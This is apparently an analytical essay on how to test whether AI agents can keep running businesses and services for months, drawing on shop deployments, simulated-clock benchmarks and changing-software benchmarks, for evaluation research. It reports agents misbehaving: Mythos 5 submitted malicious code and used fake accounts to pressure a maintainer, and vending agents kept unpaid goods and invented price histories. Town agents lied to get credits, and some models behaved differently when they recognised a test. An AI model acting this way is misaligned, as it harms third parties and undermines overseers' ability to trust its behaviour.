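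Luna also forgot a policy it had written and needed a reminder before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

In Stockholm, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café that opened in mid-April. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. In its first few weeks, the café took $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona showed internal decay within a month. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days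 it ordered the bread too late. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because the agent forgets it has placed an order once that order drops out of the window.

The baristas caught some of these mistakes. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

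AI Village, which the group AI Digest started in April 2025, comes closer to purely digital work. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work for a few hours a day towards goals that the organisers set. The organisers also add new models and change the goals, so the project's total length does not measure how long any one agent has kept up one duty.

| Deployment | Model | Length | Human help | Upstream changes |
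|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month | Restocking, wholesaling, corrections | None described |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Several months | Purchase checks, new tools, retaking control | None described |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the start | Nearly five months between the April and September reports | Attendants, reminders, a board to consult | Tools broke, cause not given; agent asks the board |
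| Stockholm café | Gemini | About a month at the time of the reports | Baristas served customers and caught mistakes | Reports concentrate on ordering mistakes |

### Decide in advance what counts as death

Before a run starts, the evaluator has to define what will end it. Checking that the program is still running isn't enough, because an agent can keep running without doing its job, as when Claudius and its manager sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Requiring a profit is too strict, because a shop with $100,000 in the bank can lose money for a long time and stay open.

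For a website, the run could end once the site has been unavailable for 72 hours in a row. The length of this grace period can decide the result. Claudius's confusion began one afternoon and continued the next morning. A limit of 12 hours off duty would have ended its run on 1 April, while a limit of 72 hours would have let it continue.

The test also needs a rule about whether the operator can add money. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had less than $5,000 of its original budget left and that it was unclear how long the experiment would last. If the operator tops up an empty account, the business continues past the point where an agent without a sponsor would have stopped.

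### Count every rescue

A real-time run is most likely to mislead when somebody helps the agent and doesn't record it. A staff member might restart a frozen program, for example, or mention that an invoice looks overdue. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise of the office shop as an agent running a business "entirely on its own, with no human input", but Anthropic's own account is very different and includes purchase checks and rescues.

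A reader had asked Andon Market for logs that separate human decisions from the agent's. That is the right request, but it requires a rule for sorting them. Four kinds of human action are worth recording separately:

- ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and workers whom the agent has hired and pays;
- approvals that the test requires, including how often the human refuses or changes something;
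- corrections, such as reminding Luna of its policy, that improve the work but don't keep the agent alive;
- rescues, without which the run would have ended.

A period of unaided survival ends only when someone rescues the agent, no matter how little effort the rescue takes. If the agent would have stopped without a new password, a two-minute password reset counts as much as a day of repairs.

It can be hard to tell a correction from a rescue, because the agent might have recovered by itself. One remedy is for staff to log any fault they notice, then leave it alone until the 72 hours are up, unless somebody could get hurt. If the agent fixes the fault in that time, it didn't need a rescue. Otherwise the run has died, and staff can revive it to see what breaks next.

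Continuing the run after a rescue gives the evaluator more data. Suppose an agent needs six rescues in 90 days. Its developer could truthfully announce that it had been in service for three months, but if the need for rescue arises at a constant rate, the agent's estimated chance of getting through 90 days without a rescue is e^(−6), or about 0.25%.

Zhu and Cai warn against treating every human intervention as proof that a system isn't an agent, and against treating a takeover button as proof that humans are in control. An agent that asks permission 40 times because the test requires it may not need any of that help to survive.

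### Swapping the model

Project Vend's business improved after its operators changed the model, the tools and the prompts. Anthropic says its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

In a persistence test, only the agent may change its model. If a provider announces that it will shut the model down and the agent moves to a replacement in time, it has passed one of the most important parts of the test. If the evaluator's staff make the switch, they have rescued the agent, and the days that follow count as a different system's run. An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids the problem, but the test then doesn't measure how it would cope with losing its model.

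Banning upgrades makes the results late, because even a 90-day run that starts on the day a model comes out can't finish until three months later. Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 in its first month, and by December 2025 the shop had moved to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5.

If the agent survives, the result is still useful after a newer model comes out, because the newer model can probably do what the older one did in the same harness. A failure goes out of date much faster, since the next model may be able to make the repair that the last one couldn't. In short tests, by contrast, a failure is more informative than a success.

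### How many runs can an evaluator afford?

Five 90-day runs without a failure would support the claim that an agent has at least an even chance of lasting that long. Five shops, each with Andon Market's starting balance, would tie up $500,000, not counting rent and the evaluators' time. Project Vend's machines in three cities don't count as three runs, because one agent managed them all.

An online service can be much cheaper. At the prices quoted earlier for one A100 processor, running five agents for 90 days, each with its own copy of Qwen3.6-27B, would cost between $10,800 and $21,600. The top of that range is slightly more than the café's budget. Agents that call a model only when there is work to do could cost less. A website also needs certificates, software updates and paid hosting, but nobody has to restock it.

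If all five agents start on the same day, they meet each event at the same age. Starting one every three weeks stretches the test from 90 days to 174, but exposes the agents to more upstream changes and helps separate the effects of age from those of the date. An update that breaks all five at once probably matters more than how long each has been running. If each agent instead fails in its own seventh week, the cause is more likely to be something that builds up, such as its notes.

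### The safety cost of live internet access

The internet connection that brings upstream changes to the agent also lets it reach everybody else. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

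AISI (2026) describes the most severe case in its October account. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

A shopkeeping agent has far less reason to attack anyone, and the filters would normally be on, so 10 in 122 can't be used to predict the rate in a persistence test. But one of the contributing causes could easily arise in a long run. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. An agent would be in a similar position if its hosting company closed its account and every legitimate attempt to restore it failed. The evaluator should give the agent an acceptable option for such cases, such as reporting that it can't continue.

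The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed them on the 28th, through general monitoring of the network, and contained the incident within about an hour. An evaluator who leaves an agent alone for weeks to avoid helping it could miss such behaviour for much longer. The people watching for harm therefore need to be able to stop the agent at any time, but they shouldn't repair it. The evaluator should report these stops separately from runs that ended because of a budget cut, since these stops depend on what the agent was doing.

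Written rules do not reliably prevent attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with a simulator in place of the internet. When the summary included a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would usually be in the prompt. Over several months, though, rules the agent learns while working may survive only in its summaries and notes.

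AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It had resumed most evaluation work by 1 October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A persistence test can use similar controls by letting the agent contact only approved services. This makes the test less realistic, because an agent that loses its hosting company can't move to a new one until somebody approves the address. The evaluator could approve several hosting companies before the test starts, so the agent can switch without human help.

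The incident also suggests that five parallel runs with live internet access may not be independent, even if each agent has its own machine and account. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but one run could still change the conditions for the next through the open internet.

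### Finding out why an agent failed

Nobody can recreate the conditions of 1 April 2025 to find out why Claudius claimed to wear a blazer, because the customers have moved on and websites and services have changed. With one failure in one run, an evaluator may have several plausible explanations and no way to choose between them.

AISI's follow-up shows a partial solution. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full record, so they could return to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, change what the model knew and let it continue against simulated responses. To test whether the model attacked because it took the maintainer for a fictional character in the exercise, they made as many as 16 additions to its summary that suggested or stated that he was a real person with no part in it. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, including those where, if asked, it would have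 said that the attack would harm a real person. Lack of information was therefore not enough to explain the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. This limit of the method will probably matter more with newer models.

To allow such replays, an evaluator should regularly save the agent's notes, prompts, files and software versions, along with the exact responses the agent receives from outside services.

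### A shop is not a replicator

An agent doing a harmless job is only a proxy for the kind that worries people, which keeps itself running when nobody wants it to. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop and opened its bank account, and the baristas had good reason to point out Mona's mistakes. But an unwanted replicator would have to manage without a legal owner or sympathetic staff, and it could not safely explain who it was to a provider's support desk.

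An unauthorised agent would also face removal. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. But they were playing with a machine that its operators wanted to keep running, which is very different from a cloud provider removing an unauthorised agent. A real-time run with a harmless duty therefore mainly tests the ability to maintain resources, one of the three abilities in METR's threat model. Testing whether an agent can withstand real attempts to remove it would mean encouraging an agent on the open internet to resist the companies whose services it uses, which is too dangerous for this kind of test.

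In other ways, running the shop is harder than replicating. A replicator doesn't have to choose candles that people in San Francisco want to buy, or order the right amount of bread. Luna's losses and Mona's rubber gloves are therefore weak evidence that an agent couldn't keep a server running. A test made up mostly of digital upkeep, in which the agent has a fixed budget and doesn't need to make sales, would measure that more directly, although it wouldn't show whether the agent could earn the money itself.

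## Replay weeks on a simulated clock

A 90-day run in real time takes 90 days, and nobody can put a second agent through the same 90 days. A simulated clock avoids both problems. The environment keeps its own date and shows the agent only what was visible by that date. When the agent has nothing to do, it asks to wait and the clock jumps to the time it chose, so weeks can pass in a few hours.

Suppose the simulated date is 1 March and the agent looks after a website. It reads its email, finds nothing urgent and asks to wait until 5 March. The environment changes the date, delivers four days of messages and lets the agent continue. If the hosting company announced a price rise on 3 March, the agent reads about it two days late. A search on 5 March must not find an announcement from 6 March.

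### ReLiveGym's eight tasks

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March to June 2026. This material is newer than the known training data of the tested models, so they couldn't remember what happened next.

| Task | Simulated length | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Price check | 14 days | Report three asset prices every hour |
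| Broker account | 14 days | Place a protective order within two hours of each trade; answer demands for funds within four |
| Daily digest | 30 days | Deliver ten popular posts from the previous day, once a day |
| Popularity prediction | 30 days | Recommend new posts that will attract at least 50 comments |
| Forecast portfolio | 31 days | Keep probabilities up to date on 60 questions about world events |
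| Breakout news | Four weeks | Warn that a betting market's price is about to jump |
| Resolution detection | 45 days | Recognise from the news when a question has been settled |
| Filing records | Two months | Enter 63 company filings in a web form, each before the next market opening |

Jin and colleagues gave each run a fixed budget for model calls and ended it if the money ran out. They told the agent the budget, the scoring rule and the end date at the start, and updated it on its spending every simulated day.

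The models tested were all fairly cheap: two versions of GPT-5.6 (luna and terra), two of Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.7-plus, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, were skipped if a cheaper model from the same family had already used up $20 in one run.

An agent that works only now and then needs something to wake it. Jin and colleagues compared three methods:

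- with *sleep*, the agent names a duration and continues when it has passed;
- with a *watcher*, the agent writes a small program that checks for something, such as a news headline, and wakes the model when it finds it;
- with a *schedule*, the agent wakes at regular times that the researchers set, and can add times of its own but not remove theirs.

### Agents that overslept

The waking method made a large difference on some routine jobs. These are average scores for doing the work on time.

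| Task | Model | Sleep | Watcher | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing records | GPT-5.6 luna | 10% | 76% | 61% |
| Filing records | GPT-5.6 terra | 23% | 71% | 83% |
| Filing records | Qwen3.7-plus | 64% | 74% | 85% |
| Daily digest | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 82% | 96% |
| Broker account | Qwen3.7-plus | 90% | 66% | 72% |

With the sleep method, agents on the two browser tasks sometimes went entire days without doing any meaningful work. In one run of the daily digest, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver the remaining digests on the last day. The harness dropped old history when the context grew too long, but it always kept the original instruction, so the agent could still see it.

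Agents often did best with the schedule, but the researchers set the alarm, which makes persistence easier. A high score shows that the agent does its job once something wakes it. An agent on an ordinary computer could set a daily alarm for itself, but it would have to think of doing so and choose a sensible interval. The sleep and watcher results are better evidence of whether it would.

Waking more often didn't always help. On the forecast portfolio, agents on the schedule woke most often and kept pushing their forecasts towards certainty, so they did worse than agents that slept.

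It also costs money. On popularity prediction, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the schedule got through an average of only about 7 of the 30 days (23%) before its budget ran out. An agent paying its own bills could stop for the same reason.

The harder tasks remained hard whatever the method. GPT-5.6 terra had the best average score for predicting price jumps, with 16.8 out of 100.

### The same agent, twice through the same month

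Jin and colleagues ran each combination of model and waking method three to six times. For the five strongest models on each task, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the waking method, particular pairings of the two, and differences between repeated runs of the same combination. Differences between repeated runs were the largest source of variation on every task.

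GPT-5.6 luna, for example, averaged 68% on the price check when it used sleep, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so at least one run must have missed most of its reports. With the schedule, the same model averaged 99%, and its scores hardly varied between runs.

Some of this variation comes from single decisions, such as whether to send one alert, and would average out over a longer test. But some comes from habits that last the whole run. On popularity prediction, agents using sleep usually picked an interval at the start and kept it. One Qwen3.7-plus run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs that woke every six hours. A recommendation was worth nothing six hours after the post appeared, so the slower agent missed most of its chances every day, and a longer test would not have changed that.

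This makes a single real-time run hard to interpret. Andon Labs' shop ran for months, but that was only one run, and another copy of the same agent might have developed different habits in its first week.

Starting several agents and keeping the best can help. Jin and colleagues launched three at once, accepted each day's output only from the one with the best record so far, and dropped weaker ones early. This raised the average score on popularity prediction in all six combinations they tried, but it did not consistently help with breakout news. The method also depends on quick feedback, and maintaining a website gives almost none until something breaks.

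They also let a coding agent rewrite the working agent's harness every three simulated days. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the rewriter, the score on breakout news rose from 11.2 to 13.3, although with only three runs the gain could be chance. With the weaker GPT-5.6 luna, it fell to 7.3. Luna had written rigid rules that didn't fit the next three days, including 47 headline patterns copied from events it had already seen. An agent that edits itself for months could harm its own performance in the same way.

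### Vending-Bench and its collapses

ReLiveGym uses a recorded world, while *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses an invented one. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the money. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy.

Here, each action the agent takes moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day. A run of 2,000 messages took five to ten real hours, and o3-mini reached simulated day 222.

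Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a single human who played for five hours. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually after a trivial mistake. An agent would try to restock on the morning a delivery was due, before the parcel had arrived. When that failed, it would try to solve an imaginary problem, though it only had to wait until the afternoon.

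In its shortest run, Sonnet decided the business had failed and declared it closed. It then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent its last 1,300 or so messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

A full memory doesn't explain these failures. Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled up, on average, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across the models, the two dates were only weakly correlated (0.17).

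The o3-mini run also shows a problem with this type of clock. Only tool calls moved time forward, so time stopped when the agent made none. Its business presumably paid no fees during those 1,300 messages, and it couldn't go bankrupt. A real business would have kept owing rent. An evaluator should count such a run as a failure at the point where the agent stopped working, even though the simulated business is still open.

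### Newer models complete the year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the test to a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and customers demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders.

The best models now work at a steady rate all year, whereas in 2025 all the models tested eventually stopped selling, on average. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, each averaged over six runs. Models still have plenty of room to improve, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

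These balances measure business skill, but surviving this test takes very little of it. An agent that did nothing could pay the fee from its starting money for 250 days. Andon Labs ends a run only after more than ten days of unpaid fees, so the idle agent would last about 260 days, long enough to pass a 90-day survival test. To last the whole year, it would need to earn a little over $200.

*AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a later vending test, points out that a final balance also reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. The useful part of a Vending-Bench result for judging persistence is the record of activity over the year, which shows whether the agent was still working in month eleven.

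### Emergence AI's simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five 15-day simulations of a town with ten agents. Four runs used a single model and one used a mixture. The agents could talk, vote on laws, steal and commit arson. Each agent had to earn energy to stay alive, and the others could vote to remove it.

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, gives the number of crimes.

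| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |

The GPT-5-mini town is the most relevant to persistence because it shows that agents can behave well and still fail by neglecting their upkeep. Its ten agents committed almost no crimes, but all of them died because they didn't do what they needed to do to stay alive.

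The evidence supports little beyond this, though. The energy rule is invented, and it's unclear whether a model that ignores it would also ignore a server bill. Ten agents running the same model in the same town are not independent tests. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town, though they say repeated runs had similar outcomes. They used cheaper versions of the models and make no causal claims about them. The crime figures are also uncertain, since the paper's agent-by-agent counts for the mixed town add up to 237, not 352.

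Agents in the Claude town cast 98% of their votes in favour of whatever was proposed, though Fortune (2026) described the town as a largely stable democracy. Akkil and colleagues also confirmed 18 cases of agents there lying about their resources, mostly by claiming to have no credits left and begging others for some. A real agent that found that begging worked might well try it on its operators, and an evaluator who sent money would be rescuing it.

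Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers say the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The researchers' own results fit this explanation poorly. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes and died out in about four days, and Akkil and colleagues write that each town's outcome was essentially fixed within the first week. If so, a one-week test would have caught most of what the 15-day test found.

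Emergence World didn't save any time, either. Its clock follows New York time without skipping ahead, and it uses live weather and news, so it is closer to a real-time run in an invented place than to a replay.

### What a replay leaves out

A recorded world does not react to the agent. This matters a lot for an agent that rents a server, because a missed payment may lead to a warning, a suspension and a demand for documents, while the recording contains only what happened to somebody else. The problem is negligible for an agent that only watches the news and sends alerts.

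Vending-Bench's suppliers react to the agent, but a language model generates their reactions. In the latest runs, Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers. Real suppliers could sue or warn each other, so a business that makes money this way may fail sooner outside the simulation.

The software an agent runs on does not age during a replay. Jin and colleagues used one pinned version of the browser harness for both web tasks and kept the price of model calls fixed, and no model was shut down during a run. They did include trouble in the things the agent watches. The price check has nine incidents at the exchanges, including a 30-minute outage, and the broker raises its requirements twice.

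ReLiveGym also ignores the time a model takes to answer. Jin and colleagues justify this because their agents act only occasionally over several weeks. For most upkeep they are right, since a minute's delay doesn't matter when a certificate has days left. But stopping the clock also hides longer interruptions. If the model's provider went down for three hours, the evaluator could pause the run and no simulated time would pass, while a real website would go those three hours without its agent.

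The biggest thing a simulated clock leaves out is the waiting. When an agent in ReLiveGym asks to sleep for three weeks, it always wakes up three weeks later. On a real machine, the program would have to survive those three weeks, and a reboot on day nine could end the run. A simulated clock can therefore test whether an agent chooses the right time to wake, but not whether it would wake.

For the same reason, a simulated clock exposes only some slow faults. A tester could have found the Patriot's timing error in minutes by setting the system's clock to 100 hours. But jumping the clock ahead wouldn't reveal that logs slowly fill a disk, because the system writes no log entries during the jump.

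### Busy weeks and quiet weeks

A simulated month may contain hundreds of decisions or almost none. ReLiveGym's price check requires 336 rounds of reports in two weeks. Vending-Bench 2 averages 8 to 16 messages a day for a year. The small website described earlier needs about three hours of human work over 90 days, and nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting.

Busy weeks test for internal decay, where an agent becomes less coherent as its history grows, and replaying them on a simulated clock can measure this well. In quiet weeks, the agent has to remember a duty that hasn't come up for a month and do it on the right day.

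Persistence needs both, but mostly the second, and existing tests concentrate on the first. Even ReLiveGym's slower jobs, the digest and the filings, give the agent something to do about once a day. None of its tasks gives the agent nothing to do for 40 days and then requires one renewal. The Claude Haiku run that slept for three weeks suggests such a test would be worth running.

It would also be cheap. GPT-5.6 terra's 30-day digest runs cost $0.27 to $5.73 on average, depending on the waking method. At the highest average, a 90-day run would cost about $17, and the 29 clean runs needed to show 90% survival would cost about $500. Stronger models cost more, but a test with five duties in 90 days needs far fewer calls than one with a duty every day, so cost is a poor reason to leave them out.

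Those 29 runs would show only that the agent survives the events the evaluator included. Replaying the same three months in every run shows how much the agent varies, but not how much one quarter differs from the next. An evaluator therefore needs several periods as well as several runs. Jin and colleagues used three periods each for breakout news and resolution detection.

### Can a model tell that the clock is artificial?

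Agents can often tell from the test that time is simulated. Vending-Bench's tool for skipping a day led o3-mini to write in 2025 that it would "advance the simulation". In one ReLiveGym run, GPT-5.6 luna planned to try out its watcher program "before advancing simulated time". The agent in Vending-Bench 2 learns from its instructions that it will be evaluated after a year. It can also search the live internet, so in the simulated eighth month it could notice that no news is more recent than the day the test began.

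新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account of how a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, handled Vending-Bench 2. The model recognized that it was in a test and recalled the original paper, including the three numbers that determine how well each product sells. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as staged and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it finished 12th.

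Fable 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested may have made its result worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows about a test. Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly, which could have other causes. Either way, the balance is weaker evidence of how it would run a real business.

Other evidence also suggests that this model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns cheating, not upkeep.

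The effect appears to be common in Anthropic's own audits. Awareness of being in a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about the effect's size or direction.

Knowing that it is being tested could make an agent seem either more or less persistent. An agent that knows someone is scoring it may check its certificates more carefully. But if it knows that the test ends on day 90, it has no reason to renew a certificate that expires on day 95. An evaluator can look for this effect by leaving the end date out of the instructions, continuing some runs to day 120, and checking whether the agent prepares for the later dates. The evaluator can also run the same quiet fortnight once on a simulated clock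 and once in real time, to see whether the simulated clock affects how well the agent does its chores.

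## Change the software and services during the test and never reset the agent

A simulated clock skips the quiet weeks, but the software the agent runs on usually stays the same. In a scheduled-change test, the evaluator alters tools, interfaces, rules or dependencies at chosen points. If an ordinary quarter would bring a dozen changes that break something, the evaluator can make them all in a day or two and check whether the agent still does its job.

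Engineers call the general method accelerated life testing. A refrigerator maker, for example, can put a door hinge through ten years' worth of openings in under a week. At 30 openings a day, ten years is about 110,000 openings, and a machine can open the door every five seconds.

A week-long test of a kitchen hinge is valid only if the hinge fails for the same reason it would in a kitchen. If the constant motion heats the hinge until its grease runs out, the test makes the hinge look less durable than it is. A week is also too short for rust, so if hinges in real kitchens mostly fail from rust, the test overstates how long they last. Similarly, a test that packs 90 days of changes into one day is valid only if those changes stop the agent in the same way they would over 90 days.

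### When packing gives the wrong answer

Compressing the test schedule gives the agent less time to respond to each change. Twelve changes over 90 days come one every seven and a half days, but twelve in one day come every two hours. A two-hour repair that would normally be finished about a week before the next change is still under way when that change arrives. If the agent then fails, it may be because it had to deal with two faults at once, which would rarely happen in practice. The evaluator can avoid this by delaying the next change until the agent has finished the repair or used up the time it would have had in practice.

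Packing a quarter's changes into a short test can also make it too easy. An agent that dealt with a package update an hour ago still has the whole episode in its context window. After six weeks without another change, it would have only its notes. The agent may also learn that something breaks every two hours and start checking everything, a habit it would not develop over a real quarter.

To check for these problems, an evaluator can run the same twelve changes at two speeds, say over one day and over two weeks, and compare how many agents fail and why. If agents in the fast runs mostly fail because they confuse two faults, while agents in the slow runs mostly fail because they lose a password, the fast test is measuring the wrong thing. Similar causes at both speeds would be encouraging, though they wouldn't prove that agents fail for the same reasons over 90 days. The 2026 benchmarks described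 below don't make this comparison because they measure time in tasks rather than days.

### Two hundred versions of a shop

Writing realistic changes by hand is slow, because one change usually requires others. If an online shop starts offering instalment payments, it also needs new customer records, eligibility rules and checkout tools. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate these changes. The shop is represented as a graph. Each point is a piece of information, such as an order number, and each link is a relation or tool that leads from one piece to another. A language model proposes an edit to the graph, and the system then writes and tests the code for the new version.

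Each sequence starts from the same shop and makes three edits in turn: adding a feature, adding shortcuts, and removing some tools. Fifty sequences gave 200 versions of the shop, and five more gave 20 versions of an airline booking system.

Removing tools lowered the success rate for four of the five models tested, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better. Qwen3-235B did worst, completing 36% of the steps in its tasks, compared with 59% in the original shop. GPT-5 fell from 56% to 45%, and its tool calls rose from 8 to 21 per task because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. An agent paying for its own computing would also pay for those retries. These are 2025 models. The system also writes new tasks for each version, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

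The researchers also gave agents records of their work in earlier versions of the shop. Most agents then made fewer tool calls but were no more successful, and some did worse. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the raw record but got worse with a summary of the same experience. Li and colleagues suggest that the summaries overgeneralised about which tools were available. Such errors are a concern for any agent that has to work from summaries for months.

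### Five versions of the same chore

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks much closer to server upkeep. Its terminal tasks form 89 chains, each with four or five versions of one job. In one chain, the agent has to serve a web page on port 8080. Later versions change the deployment method, the folder the page is served from, the permissions and the code branch.

On average, the eight models solved 43.6% of the versions but got through only 21.5% of the chains without a failure. GPT-5.5 solved the most versions, 62.8%, and completed 31.8% of the chains.

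EvoArena changes the environment only between episodes. Each version is a separate job with its own instructions and a workspace that stays fixed while the agent works. The agent therefore never finds, partway through a job, that something it relied on earlier has stopped working.

The benchmark's software tasks also remove the difficulty of working with earlier mistakes. They follow the real history of 12 code projects through chains of 5 to 15 updates. After each update, Xu and colleagues apply the correct solution, whatever the agent wrote, so the agent always builds on sound code. They do this to separate adapting to change from the damage done by earlier mistakes, but a persistence test needs to include that damage.

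EvoMem, a note-keeping system tested in the same study, saves the old text, the new text, the reason and the evidence whenever an agent revises a note. With this history available, average success on complete terminal chains rose from 21.5% to 27.6%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 31.8% to 45.5%. Old notes are useful when a provider reverses a change, or when one service still runs the earlier version. The gain also means that a poor result may be partly due to the harness, so an evaluator should try more than one way of keeping notes before concluding that a model can't handle the changes.

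### Notes that go out of date

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that changes simulated systems while an agent works through a longer series of tasks. It has 18 systems, such as cinema booking, railway ticketing and company purchasing, each with a series of 16, 24 or 32 tasks. At 26 points across the 18 series, a system changes without announcement. The railway replaces some of its trains, a file system moves its delivery folders, or certain purchases need a different authorisation tool.

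Each task starts a new conversation, but the agent keeps its notes, its saved skills and a searchable record of past work. In a second run of the same series, the researchers erase all three after every task. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Notes erased, all tasks | Notes kept, all tasks | Notes kept, first task after a change | Required updates recorded after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
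| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1% |

The records in the changing shop were misleading, but keeping notes helped all 20 models tested by Huang and colleagues. Part of that benefit came from the test's design, which limited how much agents could look up again. Even the best models' scores fell sharply when something changed.

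The agents were slow to correct their notes. In 487 cases where agents had recorded the old facts correctly, they had replaced only 21% of the outdated content after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Some of the delay is excusable, because the first task after a change doesn't always reveal the new facts. In the file system, the researchers could follow 122 outdated notes individually. By the fourth task, agents had the right version of 92. Of the other 30, agents had written down the correction and then lost it in 14 cases, seen the new information but never recorded it correctly in 12, and never looked it up in 4.

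An evaluator who scores only the tasks can miss outdated notes. An agent may find the new folder and deliver the file but leave the old path in its notes, where it will cause trouble next month. GPT-5.5 did more work than usual on the first task after a change but tried to edit its notes slightly less often. It helps to read the agent's notes after every change as well as check its output.

Recovery also depended on what had changed. After changes that moved or renamed things, the advantage of keeping notes fell by 36 points at first, but agents had regained almost all of it by the fourth task. After changes that affected which tools to use, the advantage fell by about the same amount and was still nearly 9 points short at the fourth task. Only two of the 26 changes affected tool choice, so the comparison is weak. But those two are probably the closest to the interface changes an agent on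 the internet would face, so a test of persistence should include many more like them.

### Repairs that pass the check and are still wrong

In all these benchmarks, researchers can tell when an agent has failed because they know the right answer. An agent working alone has to judge its own repairs. It can detect a crash from the error, but some failures produce no error. For example, newer versions of Python add up decimal numbers more accurately, so a total may no longer match the one a business stored in its accounts last year.

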